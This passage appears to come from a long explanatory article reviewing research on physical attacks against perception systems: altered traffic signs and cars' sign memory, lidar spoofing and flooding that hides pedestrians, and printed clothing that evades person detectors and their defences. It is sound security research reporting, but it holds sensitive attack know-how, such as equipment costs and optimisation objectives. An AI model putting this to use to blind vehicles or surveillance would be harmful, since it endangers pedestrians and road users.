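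The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, with no other vehicles or people present. A driver started about 50 metres from the sign, beyond the distance at which the car normally detected it, and approached at 5 mph, the car park's speed limit. The sign was either a stop sign or a 25 mph limit, and the team repeated each combination three times. An attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to show a stop sign before the car reached it, or a speed limit as the car passed the sign, since all three cars that read speed limits display them only at that point.

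Every car recognised the unaltered signs in every run. Of the 30 combinations with altered signs, the attack failed all three times in 28 and succeeded all three times in two. Both successful attacks were on C2's stop-sign function, one using RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and the other using SIB computed on YOLO v5. The overall success rate was 6.67%. In the original papers, the three attacks had transferred to other models 51.6% of the time on average.

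The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing, because the original papers mostly counted single video frames and the car tests counted whole approaches to a sign. Even so, the laboratory results did not predict which attack would work. FTE had the best transfer rate in the laboratory, 89.8%, and a reported success against an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars in these tests. RP2 had the worst rate, 18.9%, but produced one of the two successes. Each successful attack failed on the same car when the team computed it on the other surrogate model.

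Printed patterns from the literature would not have worked against most of the functions tested. C2 is the worrying exception, since two of the six patterns tried on its stop-sign function hid the sign on every approach. Wang and colleagues could not tell why this function was weaker than academic models. They suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned it to avoid false alarms, or that new research models take a long time to reach production cars. They informed all the manufacturers of the results. Repeating the two successful attacks on C2 after a software update would show whether its manufacturer had fixed the weakness.

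### Cars that remember a sign

While investigating why there were so many failures, the team found that some of the cars keep signs in memory. The researchers parked each car, showed a sign at the roadside for one or three seconds and then hid it. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove the car past the place where the sign had been. C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign in memory in every run, while C1 never did. A stop sign stayed on C2's dashboard until the car passed the spot, and a speed limit appeared on the display as the car went by.

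Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation, because the car remembers a sign until it passes a certain place, rather than for a set time. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from one frame to the next, typically keeps a lost object for three seconds at most. The design makes sense for ordinary driving, since a stop sign applies until the car reaches it and a speed limit applies from the sign onwards.

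The memory changes what an attacker has to achieve. Suppose that a car gets n separate looks at a sign, and that an attack succeeds on each look with probability p. To hide a real sign, the attack must succeed on every look, because one correct reading is enough for the car to remember it. The probability of that is pⁿ. To make the car register a sign that doesn't exist, the attack needs to succeed only once, and the probability is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.5 and n = 10, this gives

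hiding a sign: 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%

inventing a sign: 1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 99.9%.

Over ten looks, an attack that fools the model half the time would therefore almost never hide a sign, but would almost always make the model detect one that isn't there. To have an even chance of hiding a sign, the attack would need about a 93% chance of fooling the model on each look, compared with about 7% for creating a false one.

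The researchers who tested the 2017 stickers had instead thought that a car would probably take a simple majority vote over several frames. Their attack succeeded on 84.8% of looks in a drive-by test, and at that rate it would win a vote over ten looks about 99% of the time. Against a car that remembers a sign after seeing it once, the attack would have to hide the sign on all ten looks, and it would succeed only about 19% of the time. Whether an attack that works in the laboratory will fool a car therefore depends on how the car combines what it sees.

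The formulas assume that the looks are independent, but successive frames show almost the same scene, so a pattern that has just worked will probably work again. If every look had the same outcome, the chance of success would be p for both kinds of attack, and the memory would make no difference. Real approaches fall between these extremes.

Success also depends on distance, so Wang and colleagues multiplied the success rates for each stretch of road. They did this for speeds of 25 to 35 mph and for different assumptions about how long a car must see a sign to remember it. They applied the calculation to new outdoor measurements of the three attacks on stop signs. The table compares the results with what happened on the cars.

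| Attack | Average rate, known model | Estimate with memory, known model | Average rate, six other models | Estimate with memory, six other models | Successful combinations on the cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% | 0 of 10 |

RP2 is much weaker than it appears because its success depended on distance. It hid the sign in every frame taken from more than 25 metres away, but in only 10% of frames taken from between 5 and 10 metres. A car that remembers signs from one frame to the next would have read this one at close range, still in time to display it.

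The calculation can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. The version of SIB that creates false signs is weaker than the version that hides real ones by the usual frame-by-frame measure. Once the memory is included, its estimated success rate is 87.6% on the known model and 64.2% on the six others, well above the figures for hiding. Carmakers therefore face a trade-off, because the memory that protects a car against hidden signs also makes it retain false ones.

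### Why memory is only part of the explanation

For the six other models, the estimates average 12.6%, fairly close to the 6.67% measured on the cars. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that memory may be a major cause of the attacks' failures. But C1 had no such memory and still recognised the stop sign in all 18 runs with altered signs, so something else must have protected it. C2's stop-sign function did have a memory, yet two of the attacks succeeded against it every time, so memory was not enough to protect a car.

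The most likely other cause is poor transfer, since a pattern that exploits the peculiarities of YOLO v5 may not work on the model in C1. The scoring could also have contributed. If C1 only had to show the sign briefly for a run to count as a failed attack, a single correct reading would make the attack fail even if C1 had no memory.

Maps can't explain the failures, because the signs stood temporarily on a car park roof, where no map would have listed them. The team also found no evidence that sign recognition used anything except the camera in 12 of the 13 brands that had the feature, including every brand tested.

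### Ninety slow runs in the sunshine

The study is the broadest test of its kind on commercial cars, but it is small. Three failures in a row don't show that an attack never works, since one that succeeds on 30% of approaches would still fail three times in a row about 34% of the time (0.7³). The evidence that the attacks are ineffective comes mainly from the pattern across all 90 runs. Doing more runs would have meant testing under changing daylight, because one car already took over two hours and the team estimated that 30 runs per sign would take at least ten.

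The low speed probably helped the cars that had a memory. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. If the car got one independent look at the sign each second, and an attack succeeded on 90% of looks, the attack would hide the sign for the whole approach about 10% of the time at 5 mph and about 66% of the time at 30 mph. Attacks that failed on the roof might therefore work better at higher road speeds, although motion blur could also spoil the pattern.

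Nobody tailored the attacks to the tested cars either. Eykholt and colleagues had justified their white-box tests partly by arguing that an attacker could reconstruct a close approximation of a car's model. Wang and colleagues reply, in effect, that there is no effective general way to do this for closed commercial systems. Each claim may hold for a different kind of attacker. The 6.67% figure describes the chances of a prankster with a printer, who has only the published patterns. It is a poor guide to the chances of someone who owns one of these cars, since an owner could in principle use the dashboard to find out which patterns work.

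The paper also estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This seems high, because the figure covers all the cars sold by the five listed brands, including the one the team didn't test, and assumes that one model can represent its whole brand.

None of the 30 combinations tried to turn a stop sign into a speed limit, the effect that made the 2017 stickers famous. How a memory would affect such an attack depends on whether later readings replace earlier ones. If they do, the attacker has to control the last reading before a speed limit sign; otherwise, the first reading determines the result. This change may also be among the hardest to make. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), which tests research models, found that turning a stop sign into any speed limit was the hardest change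 it tried, probably because the two kinds of sign look so different. Changing one speed limit into another was easier.

### Signs that are not there

If the arithmetic is right, invented signs should be the greater danger to cars with a memory. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of attack on commercial cars. Two of the researchers had also worked on the study of the four cars. Their method, DiffSign, produces an image that looks to people like graffiti or an advertising logo but that a detector classifies as a particular traffic sign.

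DiffSign starts from a text-to-image model, which makes pictures from written descriptions. A search adjusts the model's internal starting point until a surrogate detector reports the chosen sign. At the same time, a second model scores how well the picture matches a description that omits the sign's obvious features, such as the word "STOP". This score addresses a weakness of an earlier text-to-image method, whose pictures often still contained such features. Those pictures were poorly disguised, and 68% of participants in a survey recognised them as real traffic signs.

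The team printed the DiffSign pictures as posters 60 centimetres across and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away. The research detector reported the false sign 83.3% of the time, averaged over frames, signs and light conditions. The rate for the false stop sign fell to 47.8% at night, while the rate for the false 5 km/h limit stayed above 96% in all conditions. The attack succeeded 97% of the time on two commercial cars from leading brands, tested with two types of sign and several positions.

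That differs sharply from 6.67%, and the memory arithmetic predicts a gap in this direction. Ma and colleagues cite spatial memorisation as a reason why even the night-time result could amount to complete success on a real system. But the two studies used different attack methods and had different aims, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of memory. Part of the gap may arise because DiffSign transfers better between detectors. In a digital comparison of false stop signs, SIB fooled the detector it was designed on 98.6% of the time but six of seven others less than 7% of the time, while DiffSign averaged 82.7% over all eight.

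Anyone who wants a car to see a stop sign can hold up a stop sign, so a computed image with the same effect is useful only if people mustn't notice the deception. Ma and colleagues argue that a picture resembling street art would arouse less suspicion and wouldn't break traffic rules as a forged or defaced sign would. They add that it could go on a billboard, the back of a vehicle or even a T-shirt. A court would probably reject the legal part of that argument if it learned the maker's purpose. Avoiding notice also matters when the aim is to hide a stop sign from cars. Putting a bag over the sign would hide it from every camera, but drivers would miss it too and somebody would soon take the bag off. An altered sign that people can still read might stay up for weeks.

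### From the display to the brakes

Of the tests described here, only those by Wang and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues used cars on the market, and neither shows a commercial car braking or running a stop sign because of a pattern. Ma's team reports that DiffSign caused unnecessary emergency stops in 100% of trials, compared with none for earlier attacks, but those stops happened on PASS, a research platform for evaluating whole driving systems.

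Most recent work is tested in conditions further from real driving. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, confine the altered pattern to a thin ring around a sign's edge, where drivers are less likely to look. They tested it by printing the signs on A4 paper and photographing them with a phone from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away. The attack succeeded 78.3% of the time on the classifier it was designed for and between 43.3% and 51.7% on three others, and it became less effective as the phone moved back. The researchers also cropped the photographs before classifying them. The set-up is similar to the 2016 test with printed pages and a phone, and it leaves the same question about detectors unanswered.

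*PHANTOM* (Shuvo and Hossain, 2025) describes a different kind of false object, a distorted picture on the road surface that looks solid from a car's viewpoint. In tests run entirely in CARLA, a driving simulator, the attack had success rates of over 90% in the best conditions. The illusion works only within about ten metres, which at 30 to 40 mph leaves roughly half a second to react. The paper also describes how the picture could be put on a real road, but the results don't show that a printed one would still work with dirt, wear and a real camera.

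Researchers have tested attacks on complete physical vehicles, though so far on small ones. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, used two low-cost research cars that drive at walking pace and steer by a single camera. Each run consisted of five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds of attack. When a projector cast false lane markings on the track, the cars steered well away from their normal course, and their computers showed almost no extra load that might have revealed the attack. Most of the other attacks in the study required an intruder to be inside the software already, so they don't count as gaming.

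These small cars had no second sensor and no defences, so errors in perception were almost bound to cause bad steering. A full driving system has more chances to recover. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time but had no effect once tracking, planning and control were running.

The effect of a hidden sign on the road also depends on who is driving. In a car like C2, the driver can still see the stop sign and is responsible for obeying it, so the attack removes a reminder. The danger is greater if the driver relies on the display, or if the car reacts to signs by itself. A robotaxi has nobody at the wheel to notice the mistake, so it would depend on other information, such as lidar and a stored map.

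## False laser echoes and two generations of lidar

Lidar can help a robotaxi when its cameras misread a scene, but an attacker can deceive lidar too. Researchers have tried the same kinds of attack on two generations of lidar sensors, so their results help us judge whether later products are harder to game.

### How lidar measures distance

The most common kind of lidar fires a short pulse of infrared laser light and times its reflection. If the light takes time t to return and c is the speed of light, the distance to the object is

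d = c × t / 2,

because the light travels there and back. Each measurement gives one point. The sensor repeats it in many directions to build a "point cloud", a three-dimensional picture in which an object detector then looks for cars and people.

A basic lidar can't distinguish the reflection of its own pulse from any other pulse of the right wavelength that arrives while it is waiting. Lidar spoofing means sending it such pulses to change t, and with it the measured distance.

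Spoofing can add or remove objects. To add a car or a wall, the attacker has to place each false point at the right distance, which requires predicting when the sensor will fire in each direction. Removing an object is easier because the attacker doesn't need to know when the sensor fires and can send enough pulses to drown out the real echoes. A pedestrian's points then scatter to random distances, and the detector finds only noise.

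### Nine sensors compared

Earlier research on lidar spoofing had concentrated on one model, Velodyne's VLP-16. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) examined nine models, including three first-generation sensors from 2016 and 2017 and six newer ones from 2019 to 2021. The team presented the work at a security symposium in February 2024.

Each newer sensor had one of two protections. Five fired their pulses at irregular intervals, so an attacker could not predict the next one. The sixth, Hesai's XT32, used coded pulses. It appeared to send two pulses for each measurement and accept only a returning pair with the right gap. According to Sato and colleagues, manufacturers added these features to keep nearby lidars from interfering with one another, so any protection against attackers was a by-product.

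Both features prevented precise injection. On the VLP-16, the team could place more than 6,000 false points and draw the shape of a car, a person or text. None of the newer sensors allowed this. The older VLP-32c didn't either, because it fires two lasers at once, so every false point produced a second one at the same distance. The attacks in earlier papers had relied on control that only the VLP-16 allowed.

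Flooding was much harder to stop. The table shows the share of real points that flooding removed within the part of the view it reached, and how often it caused a crash in a driving simulator.

| Sensor | Year | Protection | Points removed by flooding | Simulated crashes, flooding from 20 metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | 2016 | None | 78.1% | 10 of 10 |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | 2017 | None | 72.2% | 10 of 10 |
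| Intel L515 | 2019 | Random timing | 91.3% | Not simulated |
| Livox Horizon | 2020 | Random timing | 79.9% | Not simulated |
| Robosense Helios | 2021 | Random timing | 24.8% | 10 of 10 |
| Hesai XT32 | 2020 | Coded pulses | 2.1% | 0 of 10 |

The Helios lost a low percentage of its points but did no better than the first-generation sensors in the simulator. It has an unusually tall field of view, and in the middle of that view, where cars and people appear, it lost about as many points as the others. A seventh sensor, the Ouster OS1-32, lost only 28 points, but this is weak evidence about its protections because the team had no laser that matched its wavelength.

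In the simulator, Apollo, an open driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, drove at 40 km/h towards another car. The team began the flooding at seven distances, with ten runs at each, and the vehicle with the XT32 did not crash in any of the 70 runs. Yet in separate tests, the attack had hidden a car from Apollo's detector up to 32% of the time. Object tracking probably explains the difference, because it can keep following a car that the detector briefly misses.

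Coded pulses worked best against removal but did little against fake objects, because about 100 false points still got through and many detectors can recognise a car from that few. The team calculated that this level of coding reduced the success of fake cars by only 3% on average. Random timing worked better against fake cars, cutting their success rate from 80–100% to 16–34% for five detectors trained on the same data.

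The detector's training data also mattered. Two versions of one detector, trained on other data sets, still reported the fake car at least 90% of the time on average despite random timing. They could recognise a car from as few as ten points, so it was hard to hide a real car from them but easy to make them detect a fake one. A car's memory for traffic signs involves a similar trade-off.

### Attacks on a moving car

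The same group, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, then tested spoofing on a private road and presented the results in February 2025 in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. Before these tests, nobody had spoofed the lidar on a vehicle moving faster than 5 km/h, or from more than 15 metres away. A person drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards a pedestrian, who stood two metres to the side of the lane for safety. A roadside device aimed at the lidar from up to 110 metres away and followed it as the car approached. The team recorded four runs at each of six speeds, from 10 to 60 km/h, and measured how often a detector missed the pedestrian.

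Flooding was almost completely successful against the Livox Horizon, which has random timing, and driving faster did not protect the car. At 60 km/h, the detector missed the pedestrian 100% of the time between 70 and 30 metres away, and 96% of the time between 30 and 20 metres. Without an attack, it detected the pedestrian at least 76% of the time at every distance from 70 to 20 metres. During the attack, the detector saw the pedestrian more often at closer range, but by then the car could not have stopped, because braking from 60 km/h takes about 20 metres even without any reaction time.

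The team also developed a stronger form of flooding to defeat coded pulses. A sensor has to tolerate small errors in the gap between two pulses, so false pulses sometimes match the code by chance, and more of them match when they are sent at a higher rate. The new attack reaches a higher rate by targeting only the part of the scan that contains the object to be hidden. In stationary tests, it removed 96% of the XT32's points in that area, while ordinary flooding removed no more than about 20%. Over 15 seconds outdoors, it made Apollo's detector miss a car 12 metres away 98% of the time.

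The XT32 had prevented every simulated crash in the earlier study. The group did not rerun the simulation with the new attack, so it is unknown whether tracking would still prevent the crashes. But the improved attack had clearly removed most of the protection that coded pulses provided at the sensor level.

The road results were less clear for coded pulses. With another coded sensor, Hesai's AT128, the attack succeeded 100% of the time at 60 km/h while the pedestrian was more than 40 metres away. This fell to 87% between 40 and 30 metres and 50% between 30 and 20 metres. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to their device sometimes failing to pick up the lidar's light. However, even without an attack, the detector using this sensor found the pedestrian only 49% of the time between 30 and 20 metres, so it is unclear how many of the misses at that range the attack caused.

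### From the sensor to the whole car

A person was driving in the fast runs, so they show only what the detector missed. The group tested a complete driving system separately, on a small vehicle controlled by the open-source software Autoware.ai. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car. During the flooding attack, the vehicle drove into it at up to 5 km/h. In another test, at up to 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there as long as the attack continued.

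These tests go further than the sign tests on commercial cars, which checked only what the dashboard displayed. But the vehicle had a first-generation lidar, the VLP-32c, and detected obstacles with lidar alone. A robotaxi with cameras and radar could check the false points against data from those sensors.

*SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, lists three conditions under which removing an object from the lidar data would end in a collision. The attack must continue without long gaps, it must take effect close to the object, and the system must give lidar the most weight when it combines its sensors. The road experiments come close to meeting the first two conditions. Whether a commercial robotaxi meets the third depends on its software, which outsiders can't inspect.

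### Which sensor to believe

Cross-checking the lidar against other sensors helps because a laser aimed at the lidar doesn't necessarily affect the others. A pedestrian who disappears from the point cloud may still be visible to the camera and radar, and a wall made of false points won't appear in the camera image. The benefit depends on what the car does when its sensors disagree.

Suppose that a flooded lidar misses a pedestrian 96% of the time, and that the camera independently misses the same pedestrian 5% of the time. If the car brakes when either sensor reports a person, it misses the pedestrian only when both fail:

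0.96 × 0.05 = 4.8%.

If the car brakes only when both sensors agree, it misses the pedestrian unless both succeed:

1 − (0.04 × 0.95) = 96.2%.

The first rule is safer for the pedestrian, but it also lets an attacker stop the car by fooling one sensor. The second rule makes false walls harmless unless the camera reports them too, but it makes hiding a person from the lidar much more dangerous. Real systems weigh their sensors in more complicated ways, but their designers still have to choose between these errors.

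A car can't ignore the lidar whenever it conflicts with the camera, because the camera may be wrong. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) points out that harmless mismatches are common, for instance in low light or when something blocks the camera's view. The paper describes an attack that exploits this by using mirrors to add objects to the lidar's picture or remove them. A reflected object missing from the camera image looks like an ordinary mismatch, so the software has little basis for dismissing it. Mirrors are also much simpler than a laser that has to follow a moving car.

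An attacker might also feed matching false data to two sensors. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, inserted matching false objects into the camera and lidar data of 400 recorded street scenes and deceived a perception model 85.5% of the time. The result suggests that combining sensors offers little protection once the false signals match. Khan and Hasan did not build a physical attack, so the result does not show that anyone could produce matching signals on a street. Li and colleagues list the fragility of combined sensors among the problems researchers have overlooked.

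Adding a second lidar may not help much. Lidars that scan the same area can interfere with one another, so Sato and colleagues expect that usually only one covers each part of the scene. An inertial sensor gives a more independent check because it measures the vehicle's own movement and takes in no light. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) used one to detect attacks on localisation, in which false points mislead a vehicle about its own position, and to reduce the resulting error. This defence can't find a pedestrian missing from the lidar data, though, because movement data contain nothing about other people.

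### Repairs and replies

Flooding leaves a distinctive random pattern in the point cloud, so a car should be able to detect it. Sato and colleagues recommend checking for flooding and responding safely, for example by slowing down. This would reduce the danger to a pedestrian, but it would also let an attacker slow the car. Detection alone also doesn't recover the lost scene. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) explains that the flooded points are nearly random and hold no useful trace of the original shapes, so its method uses the fuller light signal from which a lidar calculates its points.

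A more complex code would be harder to match, but eye safety limits the total laser power. If a sensor divides its power among N pulses, its range falls to roughly 1/√N of what it was, so four pulses instead of one would halve the range.

Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, found a way to strengthen the code without adding pulses to the pair. Their prototype chip varies the relative strength of the two pulses as well as the gap between them. It should accept a returning pair only if

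|measured gap − expected gap| ≤ τ and |measured ratio − expected ratio| ≤ ε,

where τ and ε are the permitted errors. Distance weakens both pulses equally, so the ratio of their strengths survives the journey. A false pair that happens to have the right gap will usually have the wrong ratio.

In an indoor test with a pedestrian 40 metres away, the method preserved 73% of measurements under flooding, whereas none survived without it. The team applied the strength check to recorded data because the chip could not yet do it in real time. They tested only the original flooding attack, so the result doesn't show whether the chip would withstand the stronger version that defeated the XT32.

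Before publishing the road tests, Sato and colleagues notified companies that build highly automated cars with lidar, but their paper reports no replies. They say robotaxi companies may have their own countermeasures. The 2024 comparison could not include Waymo's lidars because Waymo doesn't sell them. Most of this evidence also comes from one circle of researchers, so independent tests would be valuable. Kentaro Yoshioka of Keio University in Japan co-wrote the sensor comparison, the road tests, the localisation study and the chip paper.

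### Skill, cost and attacks outside research

The group's attack on moving cars required equipment, expertise and conditions that an attack with a cone or a sheet of stickers does not. The system contained about $2,300 of parts, and operating it took another $11,400 of instruments and computing equipment. The team thought engineering effort could replace the most expensive instrument with a much cheaper one. The attack also required expertise in optics, electronics and software, and the researchers assumed a straight, flat road and a lidar at a known height.

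Someone who just wants a robotaxi to stop gains little from the extra effort, since a false wall has the same effect as a cone on the bonnet. Making a car fail to detect a person could be far more harmful. Sato and colleagues suggest that an attacker might want to damage the reputation of self-driving services, which could justify more expense than a prank would.

Their survey lists eight earlier studies in which researchers physically demonstrated lidar spoofing, but there appears to be no documented attack on a car in public service. The protections in newer sensors therefore came from the need to prevent interference between lidars, not from experience with hostile users. An attack could also go unrecognised, because people cannot see the laser and a car that stopped for a false wall might seem to have an ordinary sensor fault.

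## Hiding people from cameras with a cardboard box and printed clothing

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, describes in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) how eight US Marines hid from a robot built to detect people. Two of them used a cardboard box, whereas researchers needed thousands of dollars' worth of equipment to hide a pedestrian from a lidar.

### Eight Marines and a robot

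The robot belonged to Squad X, a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. The programme aimed, in part, to warn infantry squads of people approaching. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* describes how a squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to provide its training data. On the seventh day, they played a game that any Marine could win by touching the robot undetected.

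Phil Root of DARPA told Scharre that none of the eight Marines was detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two more crept forward under a cardboard box, giggling, and another stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he walked.

The story rests on Root's recollection, not a published trial. Root had managed Squad X, so he was in a good position to know, but Futurism noted that the date of the test is unclear. DARPA published favourable accounts of two rounds of field tests with Marines at Twentynine Palms, in the Californian desert: *Squad X Improves Situational Awareness, Coordination for Dismounted Units* (2018) and *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019). Neither mentions the game. Fir trees are scarce in that desert, so the game may have taken place elsewhere.

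The press accounts also don't give the robot's detection rate for Marines who walked up to it without any tricks. Even if it missed half of them, it would miss eight in a row only about 0.4% of the time (0.5⁸), so the tricks probably helped, although Marines moving in pairs aren't independent attempts.

According to Scharre, the system had learned to detect people walking, and these people weren't walking. This is an example of distributional shift, where a model is given data unlike the data it was trained on. Root knew that people posed this difficulty, and told Scharre that a tank looks like a tank even when it moves, but a walking person looks different from a standing one.

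The box and the somersaults exploited different weaknesses. A better person detector should find a somersaulting Marine because he is in full view, but no detector can find a person in the picture if a box hides him completely. A human guard would still be suspicious of a moving box with laughter coming from it, but a system designed to detect only people isn't built to flag a box.

The Marines worked this out without a computer or access to the model. Unlike a stranger, though, they knew that the training data showed people walking, because they had supplied it themselves. The system was also new. It had been trained for six days and had not yet encountered anyone trying to fool it. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023. Footage of somersaults would probably have taught the robot to recognise them, but the Marines could then have tried something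 else.

### How a printed pattern hides a person

Printed clothing can hide someone who walks normally in plain sight. Its pattern is an adversarial example, which the attacker computes to fool a particular detector.

A typical person detector scores many candidate boxes in an image from 0 to 1 and reports those above a threshold. Several boxes usually overlap the same person. Suppose three of them score 0.94, 0.71 and 0.30, and the threshold is 0.5. If a printed pattern lowers only the first score, to 0.40, the detector still reports the second box. To hide the person, the pattern has to push every box on them below the threshold.

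Attackers therefore concentrate on whichever score is highest. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, use a procedure that dates from 2019 and searches for the pattern that minimises

max(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) + α × roughness.

Each p is the detector's estimate of how likely one candidate location is to contain an object. The computer places the pattern on people in photographs, works out which colour changes would lower the highest p, makes those changes and repeats. Once that p falls below another, the computer works on lowering the new highest one. As with the altered stop signs, the search averages over many simulated views.

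The roughness term measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ, and α sets its weight. Smooth patterns survive printing and photography better. They also survive distance better, because a faraway camera blends neighbouring colours and loses fine detail. Bagley and colleagues designed their patterns around larger blocks of colour for this reason.

### From a patch to a whole outfit

In 2019 Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé published the first printable patch that hid people from a detector. It was a square that covered part of the body, and patches like it generally have to face the camera to work. Later researchers made the pattern larger, and by 2022 a group had made clothes from cloth printed with a repeating pattern, so that some of it was visible from every side. In 2023 researchers in the same line of work used a three-dimensional model of a person to compute a pattern that resembled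 ordinary camouflage.

*AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these designs on YOLOv5, using digital images. The 2019 patch hid the person 12.6% of the time, no better than a random camouflage pattern that nobody had optimised (12.8%). Repeating the patch across all the clothing raised its success rate to 62.1%, and doing the same with the 2022 pattern raised its rate from 39.1% to 96.9%. How much of the clothing a pattern covers seems to matter at least as much as its design.

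Their own design, which builds a camouflage pattern out of small computed tiles, succeeded 97.5% of the time in this test. Its success rate fell from 95.9% at 3 metres to 60.8% at 9 metres. Over the same range, the rate for random camouflage rose from 16.8% to 32.2%, because the detector is worse at detecting distant people, whatever they wear. The computed pattern's advantage over random camouflage therefore shrank from 79 percentage points to 29.

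Camera height matters too, because surveillance cameras usually look down. With the camera 5 degrees above the horizontal, the 2023 camouflage hid people 47.0% of the time, compared with 24.3% for the random pattern, but at 15 degrees and above it did slightly worse than the random one. The tile design still succeeded 88.9% of the time at 30 degrees, the steepest angle in the test.

Wang, Long and colleagues also made real clothes from the tile pattern. These hid the wearer more than 90% of the time from most directions, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect.

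### One set of clothes and nine defences

Researchers have proposed many ways to protect detectors against patches. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) suspected that these defences seemed to work only because their designers had tested them on small patches.

The team first tried a defence that limits unusually strong signals inside the detector. It measured the result by average precision, a score from 0 to 100% that is high only if the detector finds most people and raises few false alarms. Against a patch of the usual size, the undefended detector scored 37.3%, while the defended one stayed above 53%. But when the team made the patch one and a half times as wide and as tall, and computed it against the defended detector, the defence no longer made a significant difference. A person carrying a board larger than their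 own body would be conspicuous, but clothes can cover a similar area without looking so odd.

Zhang and colleagues then chose nine defences. They computed patterns for a shirt and trousers on a three-dimensional model of a person, which they placed in front of photographed backgrounds. The patterns did not have to look natural.

In the digital tests, the detector Faster R-CNN scored 88.5% when the model wore a random pattern and 0.03% when it wore the computed one. None of the nine defences raised the latter score above 6%, although for the two strongest the team had to compute a new pattern against the defended detector. On a second detector, FCOS, no defence scored above 6.8%. The team also computed a single pattern against the undefended Faster R-CNN and the two versions with the strongest defences. With this pattern, none of the nine defences scored above 17.2%.

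For the physical tests, the researchers had four sets of clothes made and filmed two people wearing them while turning in circles 4 metres from the camera. An attack succeeded on a frame if no person box with a confidence above 0.5 matched the wearer's position. The shared pattern hid the wearers from the undefended detector in 96.1% of frames and from the defended detectors in 64.8% to 98.4%.

The digital results did not reliably predict which defence would work best on real clothes. Jedi, a defence that looks for suspiciously complex areas and paints over them, had the best digital score against the shared pattern. On film, the same pattern defeated it 87.5% of the time, which put it fifth of the nine defences. The team attributes the difference to the simulated images being less realistic than the film.

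### Who wore the clothes, and what watched them

The two wearers were between 178 and 188 centimetres tall, so the study provides little evidence about how the clothes would perform on a child or a much heavier person. The percentages from the physical tests are all consistent with a total of 128 frames, and neighbouring frames from the same film are not independent. Small differences between defences therefore mean little, but the difference between a 5% and a 65% success rate is too large to dismiss.

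The wearers were hardest to hide when they stood side-on, probably because the camera then saw less of the pattern. From the front, the shared pattern succeeded more than 80% of the time against every defence. Its success rate against most defences fell as the wearers moved further away, but it stayed above 20% at every distance tested.

All the physical tests also used Faster R-CNN, a detector the attackers knew completely. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attack's performance often drops steeply when the attacker doesn't know the target's structure and parameters. In the *AdvTiles* tests, a pattern computed against one version of YOLO hid people from FCOS 97.2% of the time but from a newer YOLO only 63.2%, and these were among the results the team singled out as good. A shop's camera may use a detector that no attacker has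 been able to inspect, and none of these studies tested a surveillance system in service.

The percentages are also for single frames, while one detection may be enough to raise an alarm. The attack would then have to succeed in every frame, as with hidden traffic signs. If ten frames were independent, the shared pattern would succeed in all of them about 67% of the time against the undefended detector (0.961¹⁰) and about 1% of the time against the most resistant defence (0.648¹⁰). The true figures would be higher because real frames resemble one another. An operator who waits for several detections in a row to reduce false alarms also makes hiding easier.

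Adding a heat-sensitive camera does not guarantee detection. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) describes clothes that alter the wearer's appearance in both visible and infrared light. The team tested the clothes on five volunteers, in groups of two to four, and reports that the clothes evaded several detectors that combine both kinds of image.

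### A defence that looked strong until someone aimed at it

Training on attacked images, or adversarial training, gave the best protection in the physical tests and also shows most clearly how a test can mislead. An ordinary model learns to make few mistakes on its training images. Adversarial training instead looks for the model settings θ that minimise the average, over all training images x, of

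max loss(θ, x + δ), over every alteration δ in which no pixel changes by more than ε.

For each image, adversarial training searches for the small alteration that most reduces the model's performance, then adjusts the model to handle it. Zhang and colleagues tested a version that let each pixel change by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. Clothing changes pixels far more than that, and the team knew of no adversarial training designed to protect detectors from physical attacks.

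Adversarial training nevertheless worked very well at first. Clothes designed to beat the undefended detector hid their wearers from the adversarially trained one in only 5.5% of frames. The researchers then computed a new pattern against the adversarially trained detector, and clothes printed with it hid their wearers in 76.6% of frames.

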